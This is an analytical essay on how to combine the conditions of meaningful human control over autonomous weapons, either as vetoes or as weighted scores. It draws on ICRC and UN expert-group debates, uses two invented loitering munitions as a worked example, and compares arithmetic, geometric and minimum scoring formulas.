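# Vetoes or weighted scores: how to combine the conditions of human control over weapons

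## Human control over weapons and two ways of judging it

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), uses this definition, and many states use a similar one. Such a weapon has sensors that measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radar reflections. It compares the readings with a target profile (a general description of a kind of object, such as one type of military vehicle) and attacks when the two match. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where.

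An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A landmine fits the definition, and so do certain loitering munitions, flying bombs that circle over an area until they find a target and dive into it. The ICRC also counts the close-in guns that ships use to shoot down incoming missiles. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or home in on a target that a person has already picked, as well as software that only advises a human decision-maker. Most autonomous weapons now in service attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and an operator usually watches and can call off the attack. The ICRC is concerned that militaries are relaxing these limits.

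Governments agreed on a description of their own only in September 2026, after a United Nations group of government experts had worked on the subject for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain kinds of arms. The group's final report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as the result, without intervention by a human operator. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the group's Chair stated for the record that whether a system fits the description depends on its capability, whatever its designers intended. A system also fits if people set only a category of targets and the machine selects the individual objects.

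In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out an awkward consequence of the wording. A network of sensors, analysis software and launchers may use different components for each attack, so it isn't always possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. An assessor has to settle that before judging how well people control it.

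### Meaningful human control

According to Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, the British non-governmental organisation Article 36 was the first to use the phrase "meaningful human control", in a 2013 paper on British policy. The reasoning behind the phrase is clearest in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for diplomats by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36. Roff and Moyes derived the requirement from two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without a clear awareness of what is happening, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

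The second premise explains why the control must be "meaningful". A rule that only required a person to fire the weapon would prohibit machines from acting alone, but it would allow someone to press the button without understanding what they were doing.

It is harder to say how much comprehension is enough. Horowitz and Scharre, writing for an American think tank, describe a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot knows about the aircraft only through sensors and processors, and a computer guides the missile to its target. They hold that the pilot still has meaningful control, so haste and reliance on machines cannot rule it out by themselves. They require an informed, conscious decision, but people can be more or less informed.

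Roff and Moyes treated "meaningful" as a marker for content that policymakers had yet to supply. Horowitz and Scharre warned that, if left undefined, "meaningful human control" could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase that shifted the dispute to the meaning of "meaningful". Masoud Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), finds that the 2013 paper already used the phrase in two ways, first for the control over individual attacks that the British government should commit to, and shortly afterwards as a test for systems that the government should not develop at all. The United States objects to the emphasis on control altogether, arguing that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context and that a computer may perform some functions better than a person.

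### From a phrase to a list of conditions

An official who must approve a weapon cannot measure meaningfulness, so writers on the subject have broken "meaningful human control" into conditions, which are requirements that an assessor examines separately. The official can then find out, for example, whether an operator can stop the weapon in time, or whether anyone has tested how it behaves near civilian traffic.

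Article 36 began in 2013 with three: adequate information about the target and the context, a positive action by a human to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. Horowitz and Scharre also name three, but theirs include the design and testing of the weapon and the training of its operators. Roff and Moyes have four:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context;
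- timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

In their 2024 submissions to the UN Secretary-General, which Zamani summarises, states added more practical abilities, such as limiting the types of target, limiting where and for how long the system is used, changing the mission, and switching the system off.

These lists overlap much of the time, though not everyone accepts every entry. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute, objects that accountability applies after an attack and does not affect how the system behaves, so it cannot be part of control. Roff and Moyes included it on the grounds that people who expect to face consequences act differently beforehand. That seems right, at least about the people, and since people exercise control, it is enough to keep accountability on the list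 for now.

Diplomats have not agreed on what human control must include. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS, broke control into measures such as anticipating a weapon's effects and deactivating it in time. The Chair presented the final report at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* and said that it requires control and human judgment and specifies how people exercise them. But negotiators had removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The Convention's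 128 member countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). For now, no treaty fixes a list of conditions, so assessors have several to choose from.

The lists also lack clear instructions for use. Roff and Moyes write that predictability, information and the other elements "enhance" human control, which sounds like a matter of degree. Later in the briefing they say the elements "cumulatively" constitute meaningful human control and ask for a sufficient amount of each, which sounds like a checklist. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a paper on how states might review weapons for human control, proposes tests that can interact. For example, a weapon with a broad target profile may need a smaller area and a shorter period of operation than a weapon with a narrow one. The organisation says its framework draws no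 clear line between sufficient and insufficient control.

### What an assessment is about, and what it is for

Trabucco opens with an invented incident. An armed drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area within fifteen seconds, and requests permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires, and six noncombatants die. Public discussion then turns to whether the operator had meaningful control. Trabucco thinks this question is too narrow, because developers had set limits on the system's behaviour and a campaign planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas. People can exercise control or fail to at each of these stages, and an assessor may examine any of them.

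An assessor judging a design looks at the machine, its documentation and its test results. This work fits naturally into the reviews that Additional Protocol I requires of new weapons. But Article 36 points out that a reviewer cannot ignore the procedures and command structures around the weapon, because some of the conditions depend on them.

A planned deployment adds a place, a period and an enemy. The ICRC holds that a commander who cannot choose the specific target must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes during that time. It considers this possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

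An assessment of a single attack covers what the commander knew and could do during it. Roff and Moyes consider this the most important level of assessment. They hold that a general's orders for a whole campaign cannot replace judgment about each attack, and that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. They concede that the law does not define in practical terms where one attack ends and another begins, and a weapon that strikes scattered objects over several hours makes the boundary harder to find.

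Findings about one of these objects do not carry over to another. Zamani mentions the Uran-9, a Russian combat robot whose remote control frequently malfunctioned in Syria. An assessor who judged only the design might have given it a good score for the operator's ability to intervene, but that score would have been badly wrong for its deployment in Syria.

Assessments also serve different decisions. A ministry may have to authorise or refuse a weapon. A buyer comparing two systems wants to know which leaves people in better control, and may want to know this even if both are acceptable. An armed force may want to track a system it already owns, because control can change without any visible change in the hardware. Article 36 gives the example of an armed drone under direct human control that engineers reconfigure to take its targeting instructions from a separate computer. The system then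 needs a new review, even though the aircraft is the same. Software updates can also change control in this way.

### The conjunctive rule and the weighted index

Suppose now that the assessor has a finding on every condition and must turn them into one result.

Under a conjunctive rule, a weapon passes only if it meets every condition. Each condition therefore carries a veto, because failing it can't be offset by meeting the others. A driving examiner applies this kind of rule when failing a candidate for running one red light, however well the candidate parks. The rule suits someone who believes, as some philosophers and treaty drafters do, that every condition on the list is necessary for control.

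A weighted index works more like a school average. The assessor scores each condition, multiplies the score by a weight for the condition's importance, and adds up the results. If a weapon is hard to stop, being easy to predict can partly make up for it. This will seem natural to anyone who thinks a weapon's users can have more or less control over it.

The two rules suit different decisions. The conjunctive rule gives an authorising ministry the yes or no it needs, but it is of little use to a buyer because it rates two failing systems the same, even if one fails narrowly and the other by a wide margin. A weighted index ranks systems and registers small improvements from year to year, but using it for authorisation also requires someone to choose a pass mark, the lowest acceptable total. The conjunctive rule needs thresholds too, one for each condition.

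### Two invented munitions

An invented example illustrates the difference. An assessor scores two loitering munitions, Systems A and B, in the same planned deployment on five conditions from the lists above. Scores run from 0, where the condition is absent, to 1, where the system meets it completely.

| Condition | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding: operators know how the system works and where it fails | 0.95 | 0.75 |
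| Prediction: they can foresee its effects in this setting | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Limits on targets, area and duration | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Ability to intervene: they can stop or redirect it in time | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Accountability: identifiable people answer for its use | 0.95 | 0.75 |

System A is excellent for planning an attack. Its crew has trained on it thoroughly, it behaves in the field as it did in tests, it targets one kind of vehicle in a small area for a short time, and everyone knows who decided to launch it. After launch, people can do almost nothing to control it. This profile is plausible, since Zamani observes that autonomous munitions in general are not returnable once activated. System B is decent both before and after launch. Its crew understands it fairly well and can usually predict what it will do, and if a school bus turns into the road, they have a reasonable chance of calling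 off the attack.

Which of the two is under better human control?

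## When a condition is necessary: the argument for a veto

Anyone who regards the ability to stop a weapon as a necessary condition of human control will reject System A, however well its crew understands it, and choose System B. Someone who chooses System A probably sees that ability as one useful feature among several.

A condition is necessary for a result if the result can't come about without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the result. Suppose a bank vault has two locks with different keys, and two officers hold one key each. Each key is necessary, but only the two together are sufficient. A lamp over the locks is helpful but not necessary, because the officers could open the vault in the dark. Extra copies of one key can't replace the other.

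The veto in a conjunctive rule depends only on each condition being necessary. If the ability to intervene is necessary for human control, then a weapon that nobody can stop is not under human control, whatever else is true of it. A ministry that permits the use of any weapon meeting every condition on its list also assumes that those conditions are together sufficient. That assumption can be false even if every condition is necessary, because the list may leave something out.

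Every veto also requires a floor (a lowest acceptable level), since nobody believes that operators need perfect understanding of a weapon or a perfect ability to stop it.

### Necessary for what?

People want human control over weapons so that attacks are lawful and someone is responsible for them. Many also want it because they think that a machine's decision to kill a person violates that person's dignity. A condition can be necessary for one of these purposes and only helpful for another.

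International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, to hold back when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and to take precautions. An artillery crew can do all this with a shell that nobody can call back. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, but few lawyers conclude that shells are unlawful because a gunner cannot cancel one in flight. In an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC's delegate makes a similar point to governments, agreeing that the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself but holding that it requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.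 On this view, an attack is lawful only if people can predict and limit the weapon's effects, and they need to be able to recall the weapon only where they cannot control its effects otherwise.

The conditions rank differently for responsibility. An officer who orders an artillery strike can be held responsible for it even though the shell cannot be recalled. It is much harder to hold an officer responsible for an effect that nobody in that position could have foreseen, so understanding matters a great deal. Clear accountability is necessary for responsibility almost by definition, but it is not necessary for a lawful attack, since an attack can comply with every rule on targeting even if the records do not show clearly who ordered it.

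The argument from dignity is more demanding. Its supporters hold that a machine cannot appreciate what it takes from a person by killing them, so a human being must make the decision. If they are right, better accuracy would not remove the objection, because a weapon that never struck a civilian would still treat the soldiers it killed as objects that matched a profile. On this view, dignity requires a person's judgment about the attack, which is not among the five conditions used to score Systems A and B. Operators could understand System B, foresee its effects, restrict it, stand ready to stop it and answer for it afterwards, and the machine alone would still choose which vehicle to hit. For anyone who accepts this argument, the five conditions are not sufficient, even if each is necessary.

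### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions and presented both as necessary. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility to systems made up of people and machines. On that account, a person has the control that responsibility requires if the process that produces the action responds to reasons and belongs to the person in the right way.

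Their "tracking" condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the environment. Suppose a commander has good reason not to strike ambulances. A munition that dives on any vehicle of the right size and temperature will also strike an ambulance that fits that description, so its behaviour does not track the commander's reasons. To check for tracking, an assessor asks what the weapon would have done if the facts had been different. A weapon could in principle satisfy the condition without anyone watching it or holding a switch after launch.

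The "tracing" condition requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who is in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. Tracing can fail when no one person has all the relevant knowledge. For example, the engineers may know how the sensor behaves but not where the army will use it, while the commander knows the terrain but little about the sensor.

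Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. An officer may fully understand that a crude munition will hit ambulances and launch it anyway. The outcome then traces back to a well-informed person, but the munition still does not respond to the reason for sparing ambulances. Conversely, a munition trained on enormous amounts of data might respond to all the right facts even though nobody who built or used it could have predicted this.

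This is good support for a veto on tracking and on tracing, but weaker support for a veto on any particular item in a practical list, because the two conditions are so abstract. Being able to stop a munition is one way to make its behaviour follow people's reasons, but a better sensor or a narrower search area may be another.

### Three jobs for a person

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini stay closer to military practice and assign three roles to human control. As a "fail-safe actor", a person helps prevent a malfunction from resulting in an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. As an "accountability attractor", a person meets the legal conditions for responsibility if the weapon breaks the law. As a "moral agency enactor", a person ensures that a moral agent, rather than a machine,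 makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

The roles correspond roughly to lawfulness, responsibility and dignity, and each can fail without the others failing. An operator with half a second to approve a machine's choice of target may be accountable, in the sense that a court could find their name on the order, yet have no realistic chance of catching a malfunction. The operator also hardly exercises moral agency.

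Amoroso and Tamburrini want rules that set the level of human control according to the features of a weapon and its mission (what it attacks, where, and how it operates). The levels range from having a person deliberate about each target to giving a person only a short time to veto the machine's choice, and the stricter levels are the default. The three roles stay fixed, but what people must do to fill them varies.

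### The veto argument

With these functions in hand, a supporter of the conjunctive rule can argue as follows:

1. Human control over a weapon requires that people perform certain functions, such as preventing mistaken attacks and answering for the outcome, and it requires all of them.
2. Each condition on the list secures a distinct function.
3. No surplus on the other conditions secures that function.
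4. So a weapon that fails one condition leaves a function unperformed, and is not under human control.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but one premise, that each condition has a distinct function, is a little doubtful for the list in the example. Prediction and limits are both meant to keep a munition away from civilians, and operators want to understand a system largely so that they can predict what it will do. Where conditions overlap like this, weakness on one may do less damage when another is strong.

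System A seems to support the claim about surplus, though. Suppose its crew launches it at a military vehicle and a school bus then turns into the road. Most of what earned the weapon its scores of 0.95 happened before the launch. The crew may know exactly how the sensor will classify the bus, and a particular officer will be accountable for any deaths. But the crew cannot stop the munition, so neither that knowledge nor the officer's accountability protects the bus.

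### A weapon over the sea

Now suppose a navy adapts System A. The crew still can't recall it, so its score for the ability to intervene stays at 0.10. But the navy uses it only over a small area of open sea, where it searches for one class of warship for four minutes and then destroys itself. The crew surveys the area by radar before launch.

A cargo ship moving at 20 knots covers about 2.5 kilometres in four minutes. If the crew has surveyed the search area and a belt 2.5 kilometres wide around it, and found no civilian vessel, then no ship of that speed can enter the area while the munition is active. For a fast ferry at 35 knots, the belt has to be about 4.3 kilometres wide. The necessary width is the highest speed of anything that might arrive multiplied by the time the weapon is active. A munition that searched for two hours would need a belt 74 kilometres wide to exclude even the cargo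 ship.

The purpose of recall is to protect whatever might arrive after the launch. With the four-minute weapon, nothing can arrive, because the time is short and the area is small. These two limits therefore provide much of what people wanted from recall, which is a counterexample to the claim that strength in other conditions never secures the function of a missing one.

The same limits achieve much less on land. A bus at 60 kilometres an hour covers four kilometres in four minutes, and it may come out of a garage that no survey would have searched. An assessor who accepts the substitution at sea need not accept it for the original System A.

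Even at sea, other safeguards don't fully replace recall, because recall also lets people correct their own mistakes. An analyst might realise one minute after launch that the ship everyone took for the warship is a hospital ship. The surveyed belt doesn't help, since the ship was inside it all along, and self-destruction after four minutes comes too late if the munition strikes after two. The same limits apply if a warship's crew surrenders after launch. A short search makes a surrender or similar change less likely during the search, but it also leaves less time to discover an error made beforehand.

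In the United Nations transcript, Finland's delegate observes that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. For a shell, that point is the moment of firing. Requiring that a weapon be recallable until impact would therefore rule out artillery as well as the naval version of System A. It seems more reasonable to ask how long a weapon operates beyond its point of no return, and how much can change or be learned in that time.

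### Necessary functions, interchangeable means

The naval example suggests a reply to the veto argument, which is that the functions may be necessary while the means of securing them are interchangeable. In the vault example, the second lock must be opened, but a competent locksmith can do that without the second key.

An assessor can take account of this without giving up the conjunctive rule. The original list for System A required all of understanding, prediction, limits, the ability to intervene, and accountability. A revised list could replace the fourth condition with a requirement that *either* operators can stop the weapon in time *or* the weapon is active so briefly, in an area surveyed so well, that nothing new can enter between launch and shutdown. The naval version meets this requirement, but the original System A, which flies over roads, does not, so it still fails the whole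 assessment.

Failing any condition on the list is still a veto, including the condition that can be met in more than one way. The list also remains quite different from a weighted index, because a substitute for intervention counts only if it serves the same purpose. Even excellent accountability doesn't affect whether the munition hits a ship that arrived after launch, so it can't substitute for intervention.

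But the reply can go too far. An assessor can check whether it has by trying to describe a weapon that does well on all the other entries but fails this one. If no such weapon is possible, the veto no longer adds a requirement of its own.

An assessor can reach that point by counting the same merit twice. The naval version already scores 0.95 for its limits on targets, area and duration. If an assessor requires 0.7 on that condition and also accepts 0.7 on it as a substitute for the ability to intervene, every weapon that passes on limits also passes on intervention, so the entry for intervention has no effect. The substitute must require more than the weapon already has to achieve, which is why the revised entry above includes the survey and what can enter the area.

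Vague alternatives have a similar effect. A requirement that operators can stop the weapon "or take other appropriate measures" excludes almost nothing, since a manufacturer can always point to some measure. If the function is also vague, such as compliance with the law, nearly every condition on the list contributes to it, and each starts to look like a substitute for the others.

Pakistan found a version of this problem in a sentence the Chair of the UN expert group proposed in the final week of its talks. According to the United Nations transcript, the sentence allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the use of the weapon will comply with humanitarian law. Pakistan's delegate warned that this determination could become a substitute for control. A state might satisfy the requirement by forecasting in good faith that its weapon would behave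 lawfully, however little it could constrain the weapon afterwards. The delegate contrasted care, a standard of conduct, with capacity, an ability to act. A careful forecast is useful, but it can replace the capacity to act only under conditions like those of the naval example, where the forecast covers everything that could plausibly go wrong.

### What the 2025 draft made necessary

The GGE on LAWS rolling text, as of 18 December 2025, contains several kinds of requirement, distinguished mostly by small differences in wording. It states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with international law. This makes control as a whole a necessary condition of lawful use, although "context-appropriate" allows its amount and form to vary.

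The draft then uses weaker language for the means of control. States "should" ensure such control through a series of measures, which the draft introduces with "inter alia" (among other things). "Should" makes the measures recommendations, so a state that omits one has not broken a rule. "Inter alia" means the list is incomplete, so a state could adopt every measure and still have more to do. The phrase doesn't by itself make the measures optional. But according to the United Nations transcript, Bangladesh's delegate warned in the final week of talks that expressions such as "include inter alia" in a later version risked turning safeguards into options.

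One of the measures contains an either/or of the kind just described. States should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, so a self-destruct mechanism is enough on its own. But "timely" applies only to deactivation by people. A munition that destroyed itself after six hours over a city would fit the wording as well as one that did so after four minutes over the sea. Another measure, on limiting duration and area, might rule out the six-hour munition, but it is also worded as a "should".

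The prohibitions are much stricter. Nobody may use these weapons if they are inherently indiscriminate, if they cause superfluous injury by their nature, or if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Because operators must be able to do both, the prohibition applies if they can anticipate the effects but can't limit them, or the reverse. Each of these two conditions is therefore a veto, and existing law sets the minimum standard.

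The five conditions from the example therefore receive quite different treatment:

| Condition | Requirement in the December 2025 draft | If a weapon fails |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | States "should" ensure that commanders and operators understand capabilities and limitations | The state has not followed a recommendation |
| Prediction | Prohibition on use if nobody can anticipate the effects as the law requires | Nobody may use it in those circumstances |
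| Limits | The same prohibition if nobody can limit the effects; particular limits on area, duration and engagements are a "should" | Nobody may use it if its effects escape the limits that the law requires |
| Ability to intervene | States "should" ensure timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or a similar mechanism | The state has not followed a recommendation |
| Accountability | States "must" ensure individual accountability, in line with their existing obligations | The state has breached a duty, but the draft does not ban the weapon for it |

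System A's score of 0.10 for the ability to intervene would not have ruled it out under this draft. The draft would not have prohibited the weapon if its crew could anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires, and a self-destruct mechanism would have satisfied the recommendation. The case against System A would have to use the bus to argue that the crew could not adequately anticipate or limit the weapon's effects over a public road.

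An earlier draft had a broader veto. The rolling text of November 2024 would have prohibited using such weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A finding that people lacked control would have been enough by itself to rule out the use. By December 2025, the draft instead described control as "needed" for compliance.

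### What humanitarian organisations wanted to prohibit

Human Rights Watch and the ICRC both wanted to extend the prohibitions to autonomous weapons that target people. In Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty asked governments to make this change, though she was willing to leave it for later negotiations. Meanwhile, she urged them to keep the measures on the chain of command, operational limits, changes to the mission and deactivation.

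The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) provided wording for the prohibition, which would cover any such weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, since a wounded or surrendering soldier may still match the profile. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

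The same paper proposed restricting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. A tank does not often become a civilian object, but a civilian bus that an army sometimes uses to carry troops is a military objective only during that use. A weapon programmed to attack the bus may arrive after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

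These proposals work as vetoes that an assessor applies before scoring anything. The prohibition would exclude a munition designed to hunt individual soldiers even if it scored 0.95 on all five conditions. That makes sense if the objection is about dignity, because none of the five scores measures dignity. The ICRC's argument about surrendering soldiers is different, since it depends on what sensors can recognise and how commanders use them. Better technology could weaken that argument without affecting the one from dignity.

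### All of the measures, or some?

By the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the draft listed four measures: a responsible chain of command with a human legal assessment, limits on effects, no substantial change to the mission without human approval, and deactivation. Governments openly disagreed about whether a state had to take all of them, which would make each one a veto.

In the United Nations transcript, the ICRC's delegate insisted that all the measures are required for autonomous weapons, although their details will vary from case to case. The delegate pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration, and that the measures on limits and deactivation were worded only in terms of what people "can" do, so operators would have to be able to deactivate the weapon but might never need to do it. Sri Lanka likewise wanted the core elements of human control to be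 mandatory baselines, and Pakistan objected to treating the measures as a menu from which states could choose.

Canada denied that the measures were cumulative obligations. Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances, and Israel described them as practical tools that states might use where appropriate. All three saw control as a means of complying with the law, so they saw no reason to require a particular measure if a state could comply without it. Russia took this position furthest at a later meeting, according to the transcripts of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia called human control an important element in ensuring compliance, but wanted each state to choose the specific forms and methods. Each state would then judge its own substitutes, and nobody else could tell whether the veto still excluded anything.

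The United States generally opposed new rules, but according to the United Nations transcript it considered three measures always necessary under the existing rules on attacks: using the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assessing its anticipated effects, and limiting civilian harm. Its delegate said that the draft's "can" was too weak for the last measure, because the law requires more than the ability to limit the effects. But the delegate added that neutralising a weapon or intervening in its operation is sometimes not feasible, and proposed to require those measures only "to the extent feasible". The United States also objected to "timely" deactivation, arguing that humanitarian law sets no abstract time limits on weapons. It preferred to neutralise or deactivate a weapon once it no longer served its military purpose.

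The American list therefore requires three conditions in every case and the rest only where feasible. The either/or in the naval example excuses a weapon from the recall requirement only if something else does the same job, whereas a feasibility clause excuses it because recall is impractical and requires no specific replacement. The duty to limit civilian harm still applies and may fill the gap, but an assessor would have to show that it does. A missing function isn't less important just because it is technically difficult to provide, and if anything the difficulty is a reason to look harder for a substitute.

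Ireland proposed that people "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgment throughout a weapon system's operation. In response, Singapore gave the best practical argument against a universal duty to intervene. Its delegate doubted that a person could intervene meaningfully in the few seconds an air-defence system may have to respond to incoming threats. Norway replied that the wording did not require constant control. If the law requires a judgment at some moment, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment. This seems the better reading, and it is consistent with accepting a short-lived defensive system. It also explains why a munition that searches for hours is harder to accept, since the law may require a new judgment whenever circumstances change.

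Norway described the Chair's introduction to the measures as "quite clever" because it presented them as neither mandatory nor optional. Such wording can be useful to diplomats, but an assessor has to decide whether a weapon fails when a measure is missing.

### The text that governments adopted

On 3 September, the day before the talks ended, the Chair presented a revised draft that dropped a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The Chair explains the deletion in the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some governments would not accept "shall" because it suggests a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations.

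The final report, which governments adopted by consensus the next day, still requires control, according to the Chair's summary. The word order changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Pakistan and others had resisted the change because it separates "human" from "control" and might suggest that a machine could control itself. Israel welcomed it because the older phrase could suggest continuous supervision.

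Türkiye put a narrow reading on the record shortly before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, it understood that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and did not require constant direct control. It read each "must" in the text as reflecting a state's existing obligations. Its examples of paragraphs containing "must" included the one on legal reviews but not the one with the control measures, although it said that its list was incomplete. Neither Türkiye's statement nor the Chair's summary quotes the words that introduce the measures. Together they support a veto when control as a whole is absent, but they don't establish one when a particular measure is absent.

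The Review Conference in November left open whether any future rules would be legally binding, after opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). An assessor who fails a weapon solely because nobody can recall it therefore can't rely on an agreed international list, and has to show which function can't be performed without recall.

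## Compensability: what a weighted score assumes

A veto can only find that people control a weapon or that they don't. But *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) says control is "not a binary concept" and describes five ways people can control a military machine, each of which places different demands on them.

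The operator of a small reconnaissance drone steers it from moment to moment and has to know what is happening around it. The Reaper, a large armed drone, needs a team of a pilot, a sensor operator, a mission coordinator and an analyst, who each see part of the situation and must together see all of it. The crew of a Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, control it beforehand by specifying which radar signature it should look for. It then searches for two hours without them, so they have to anticipate what it might encounter. People who give a machine only a goal and let it choose its own actions must also understand how it derives those actions from the goal. The fifth arrangement is real teamwork between people and machines, which van Diggelen and colleagues did not yet consider feasible. They regard none of the five as best in every situation.

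If control varies this much, a yes-or-no verdict loses information. Suppose engineers add a radio link to System A, the munition that its crew can barely stop after launch, and its score for the ability to intervene rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Under a conjunctive rule with a floor of 0.50, the weapon fails both before and after the change. In a weighted index with equal weights, its total rises from 0.78 to 0.82. The ministry can see the improvement and compare it with what the same money would have achieved in training.

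### Degrees without trades

This is a good argument for scoring each condition, but adding the scores together also assumes that strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. Control could come in degrees even if that were false. A convoy that stays together can be faster or slower, but it moves at the speed of its slowest ship, so a better engine in any other ship makes no difference.

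A rule can also let success on one condition make up for failure on another without grading any condition by degree. For example, an assessor could give each of the five conditions a yes or no and pass any weapon with at least four yeses.

Van Diggelen and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree, but they do not argue that strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. They hold that meaningful control has two minimum requirements. People must have enough mental capacity to exercise it, and the machine's behaviour in its setting must be predictable enough. They apply such requirements to *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about swarms of tiny drones that hunt people by their faces. An operator would have to know how the drones treat bystanders, lookalikes and half-hidden faces. Van Diggelen and colleagues think this unlikely and judge the drones insufficiently controllable,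 without asking whether some other merit might compensate. Choosing a munition like the Harpy over a remotely piloted aircraft resembles the either/or in the naval example more than a trade at a fixed rate, because the army no longer needs a reliable radio link but now needs a crew who can anticipate events.

Compensability is the degree to which a high score on one condition can offset a low score on another. The formula that combines the scores determines how much compensability an assessor accepts.

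### Three formulas

Let x₁, x₂, … xₙ be the scores on n conditions, each between 0 and 1, and let w₁, w₂, … wₙ be their weights, which add up to 1. Three common ways to combine them are:

- the weighted arithmetic mean, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ;
- the weighted geometric mean, x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ, which multiplies the scores after raising each to the power of its weight;
- the minimum, which is simply the lowest of the scores.

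The ordinary weighted index is an arithmetic mean. One of the schemes published in 2026 uses it, and another takes the minimum. With five equal weights of 0.2, System A's arithmetic mean is 0.2 × (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.10 + 0.95) = 0.78. Its geometric mean is 0.95^0.8 × 0.10^0.2, or about 0.61. System B scores 0.75 on every condition, so every formula gives it 0.75.

| Formula | System A | System B | Ahead |
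|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.78 | 0.75 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.61 | 0.75 | B |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.75 | B |

The ranking reverses even though the evidence about the two munitions is the same in each row. The rows differ only in how far System A's strengths can offset its one weakness.

All three formulas belong to the family of power means, which have the form (w₁x₁^p + w₂x₂^p + … + wₙxₙ^p)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. The value of p therefore determines how far high scores can compensate for a low one. With the arithmetic mean, the gain needed elsewhere to offset a given loss is the same however low the score already is, as long as the other scores have room to rise. With the geometric mean, the gain needed grows as the low score gets lower. With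 the minimum, raising the other scores doesn't change the result.

Systems A and B tie when p is about 0.76, so System A scores higher only if compensation is full or nearly full. Someone with even modest doubts about trading these conditions off against each other should prefer System B.

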